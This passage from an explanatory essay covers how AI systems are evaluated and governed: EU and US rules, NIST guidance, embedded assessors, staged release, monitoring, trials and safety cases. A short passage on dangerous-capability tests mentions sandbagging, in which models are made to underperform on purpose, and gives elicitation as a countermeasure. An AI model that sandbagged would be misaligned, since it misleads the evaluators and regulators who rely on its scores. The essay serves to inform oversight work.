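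The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that are appropriate to the intended purpose. This usefully prevents a company that measures 83 percent from then deciding that 80 percent was all it needed. But the company still proposes the threshold, so the hardest judgment, how high the threshold should be, is left largely to the party with the most to gain from a low one.

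Technical standards could eventually make "appropriate" more definite. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

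The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in an amendment that received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 15 will apply to uses such as hiring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, so no company has to meet it yet.

### Guides that nobody has to follow

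In the United States, general guidance on testing language models is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft that NIST published for comment in January 2026. The draft covers how to define an objective, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

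The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this draft and addresses outside evaluators. Its advice is mostly about whether the score is sound and whether the test matches the intended use. For example, if a company will use a model to talk to customers, the prompts and style of conversation in the test should resemble real ones. The guide also warns that evaluators who mark answers automatically will tend to pick abilities that a machine can mark, even if they aren't the ones the user cares about. The network therefore recommends checking automatic marks against human judgments on a representative sample. It describes automated tests as especially valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review.

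The guide excludes the interpretation of results and leaves evaluations of agents mainly to other documents. An evaluator can follow it fully and get a trustworthy score of, say, 87 percent, but no advice on whether that score is high enough to deploy the model.

Researchers at Princeton University tried to bring that question into AI 800-2. In a comment on the draft, they asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability, with separate results for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They also want evaluators to say whether a result supports *augmentation*, in which a person checks the system's work, or *automation*, in which nobody does. An agent with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable for augmentation but inadequate for automation.

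Human review can make an agent's frequent failures much less harmful. If the agent fails on 10 percent of tasks and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of those failures, only 1 percent of tasks end in an uncaught failure. But reviewers may catch fewer as they get used to seeing correct work, so an evaluator would also need to measure how the share they catch changes over time.

The comment's other main proposal is that reliability thresholds should inform decisions to deploy AI. The idea comes from aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target that depends on the consequences of its failure. The Princeton researchers don't propose any threshold values, but separate figures for reliability would help even without thresholds.

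NIST took a different approach in an August draft, AI 200-2. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method by which an organisation designs its own assessment. (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation".) The organisation starts with what it wants the system to achieve, then assembles a set of "events", as in an athletics competition, to produce data on it. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests.

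A hospital that used the method could test a transcription program on recordings from its own wards, which would provide better evidence about the program's use there than any public benchmark. However, the result would be hard to compare with another hospital's. A columnist for Corporate Compliance Insights also warns from experience that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

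### Laws for the largest developers

Several US states have passed laws regulating companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit serious risks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California also requires published frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and allows 15 days for incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

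None of these requirements sets a minimum score. The $500 million figure only determines which companies the law covers. California requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them set those thresholds themselves.

This is partly because the laws address a different worry. A retina program is dangerous if it does its task badly, while a general-purpose model may be dangerous because it does something like planning a cyberattack well. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so the developer has a reason to want one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, points out that developers can program models to underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an honest evaluator can get a low score by prompting the model poorly. The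 international network's guide therefore advises evaluators to work at *elicitation*, which means trying different prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do.

When a company publishes a framework, an auditor can check whether the company's conduct matches what it promised. However, a company can pass such an audit by promising little.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders who see only a published score have to trust the developer about which version it tested, how many attempts it made and what it left out. In autumn 2026 two developers gave some outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff at the nonprofit evaluator METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded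 assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An assessor with this kind of access could check whether the model on sale is the one in the test report, or find an unfavourable result missing from the report. Someone who sees only a leaderboard can't do either. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have similar access but more power, because they work for an authority that can order a bank to stop doing something, whereas METR can publish its findings and leave the decision to others. A company that grants access voluntarily may also be able to withdraw it, which could make an assessor reluctant to be harsh.

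### Releasing in stages

The invoice program from the previous section sent one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, at a cost of $100,000. It would probably have passed a test of 1,000 invoices. The firm can learn more by giving the program real work in stages.

The firm can begin in *shadow mode*, in which the program proposes payments while staff continue to make them. The invoices are then a sample of those the program will handle once deployed, and its mistakes cost nothing. After 3,000 invoices without a severe failure, the rule of three puts the rate of such failures below about one in 1,000. That bound is too high to rule out the problem, so the firm next lets the program pay invoices of up to $500 without approval and blocks anything larger. If one payment in 10,000 still goes to the wrong account, each error costs at most $500, and the expected loss from severe failures falls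 from $10 per invoice to no more than 5 cents. The firm can raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

Staged release works because it limits the harm from failures before anyone knows how common they are. It works less well if the early cases differ from later ones. A firm that starts with its regular domestic suppliers will learn little about foreign invoices, where a misread account number may be more likely. Staged release also requires the ability to return to an earlier stage. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

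### Watching for change

After full release, an organisation has to keep checking whether performance has changed. Suppose the spam filter's true accuracy is 95 percent, and every week someone checks a random 200 of its decisions. On average, ten will be wrong. If the engineers investigate whenever 16 or more are wrong, they will have a false alarm about twice a year. If accuracy drops to 90 percent, they have an 86 percent chance of noticing in the first week. If it drops only to 94 percent, they will take between six and seven weeks to notice on average, and they would need a larger sample to catch it sooner without more false alarms.

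Somebody has to label those 200 emails correctly every week. Relying on complaints takes less work but is misleading, because people notice advertisements in their inbox but rarely notice that a genuine email is missing. A stricter filter could therefore produce fewer complaints while losing more genuine mail.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts what organisations monitor into six categories. Only one covers whether a system still works as intended. The others are the infrastructure it runs on, how people interact with it, attacks and misuse, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. The workshop participants agreed that monitoring is needed, but Rao and colleagues found few established methods for it. Organisations also share little information about incidents,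 so one company may have to discover for itself a failure that another has already had.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that no test designer thought of. The Princeton researchers recommend following the example of US aviation, where pilots and others have used a confidential system to report mistakes and near misses for decades. Reports alone don't give a failure rate, because ten reports could come from 1,000 uses or from 10 million, and a company that looks harder for problems will report more of them. An incident database therefore also needs the number of uses, but AI developers usually don't publish usage figures for particular kinds of task.

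### Trials

None of these methods shows what would have happened without the system. Researchers can estimate that with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the system. The Oxford randomised trial of medical chatbots found that people with a chatbot made no better choices than people without one, although the models scored well when tested alone.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops the philosopher Alex London's comparison between medicine and machine learning. Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work, and this is justified because trials have shown that patients do better. Machine learning models are likewise opaque and based on associations in data instead of a theory. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that medicine offers a research strategy for machine learning, but they don't think the resemblance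 alone proves that the same methods will succeed.

A practical difference is speed. Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a sepsis alarm reduces deaths among high-risk patients from 10 to 9 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, it needs

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

patients in each group. (The number 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates.) If chance assigns whole hospitals instead of individual patients, the trial needs more, for the same reason that related questions add less information to a benchmark. A drug is still the same molecule when such a trial ends. A language model's developer may have replaced it twice. Trials therefore make most sense for stable products with serious consequences, or for questions that outlast one version, such as whether doctors act on alarms at all.

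### The safety case

An organisation that has a benchmark score, results from shadow mode and a monitoring plan still needs to explain how together they support deployment. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

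A safety case starts with one claim and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence that can support it. For a refund agent, it might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The agent may issue refunds of up to $500 without approval.
- **It can't exceed the limit.** The payment system blocks larger refunds, and engineers have tried to get past the block.
- **It seldom pays the wrong amount.** It was right on 98 percent of test cases and 97 percent of 3,000 real requests in shadow mode.
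- **Staff can correct mistakes.** They check a random sample every day and can reverse a refund for a week.
- **New versions don't inherit the permission.** Each one goes back to shadow mode.

The benchmark score supports only part of one claim here. If the test questions turned out to have leaked, the firm would still have the results from shadow mode, and the $500 limit would still hold. An argument from the score alone would give no support for deployment if any one of its premises were false.

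The weakness of safety cases is that their writers usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this made them less careful in looking for reasons to doubt its safety. An independent reviewer whose job is to refute the argument gives some protection, and assessors embedded in a company would be well placed to do that.

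### The cheapest comparable evidence

Benchmarks are quick and cheap. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can run one repeatedly while building a model, which nobody could do with a clinical trial. A benchmark also tests every model on the same questions, so a buyer can compare products from companies that would not cooperate on a joint study. Benchmark results may be the only evidence a small firm can afford.

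The saving is largest when a benchmark is used to decide what to test next. Suppose a hospital group is considering ten transcription programs, and a proper trial on its wards costs $200,000 per program. If running a benchmark costs $2,000 per program and the group takes only the best three to trial, it spends $620,000 instead of $2 million. This works as long as the best programs for the wards are among the top three, even if the scores don't match performance on the wards.

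Even shortlisting programs by benchmark score can fail. If the benchmark consists of clear recordings in standard English, it may eliminate the only program that can handle a noisy ward and a strong accent, and the group will never find out because it won't have tried that program. Adding a few dozen of its own recordings to the benchmark would take little effort and make this mistake less likely. But the group would still need the trial before letting the chosen program write in patients' records, because a wrong dose counts as only one wrong word in the score.
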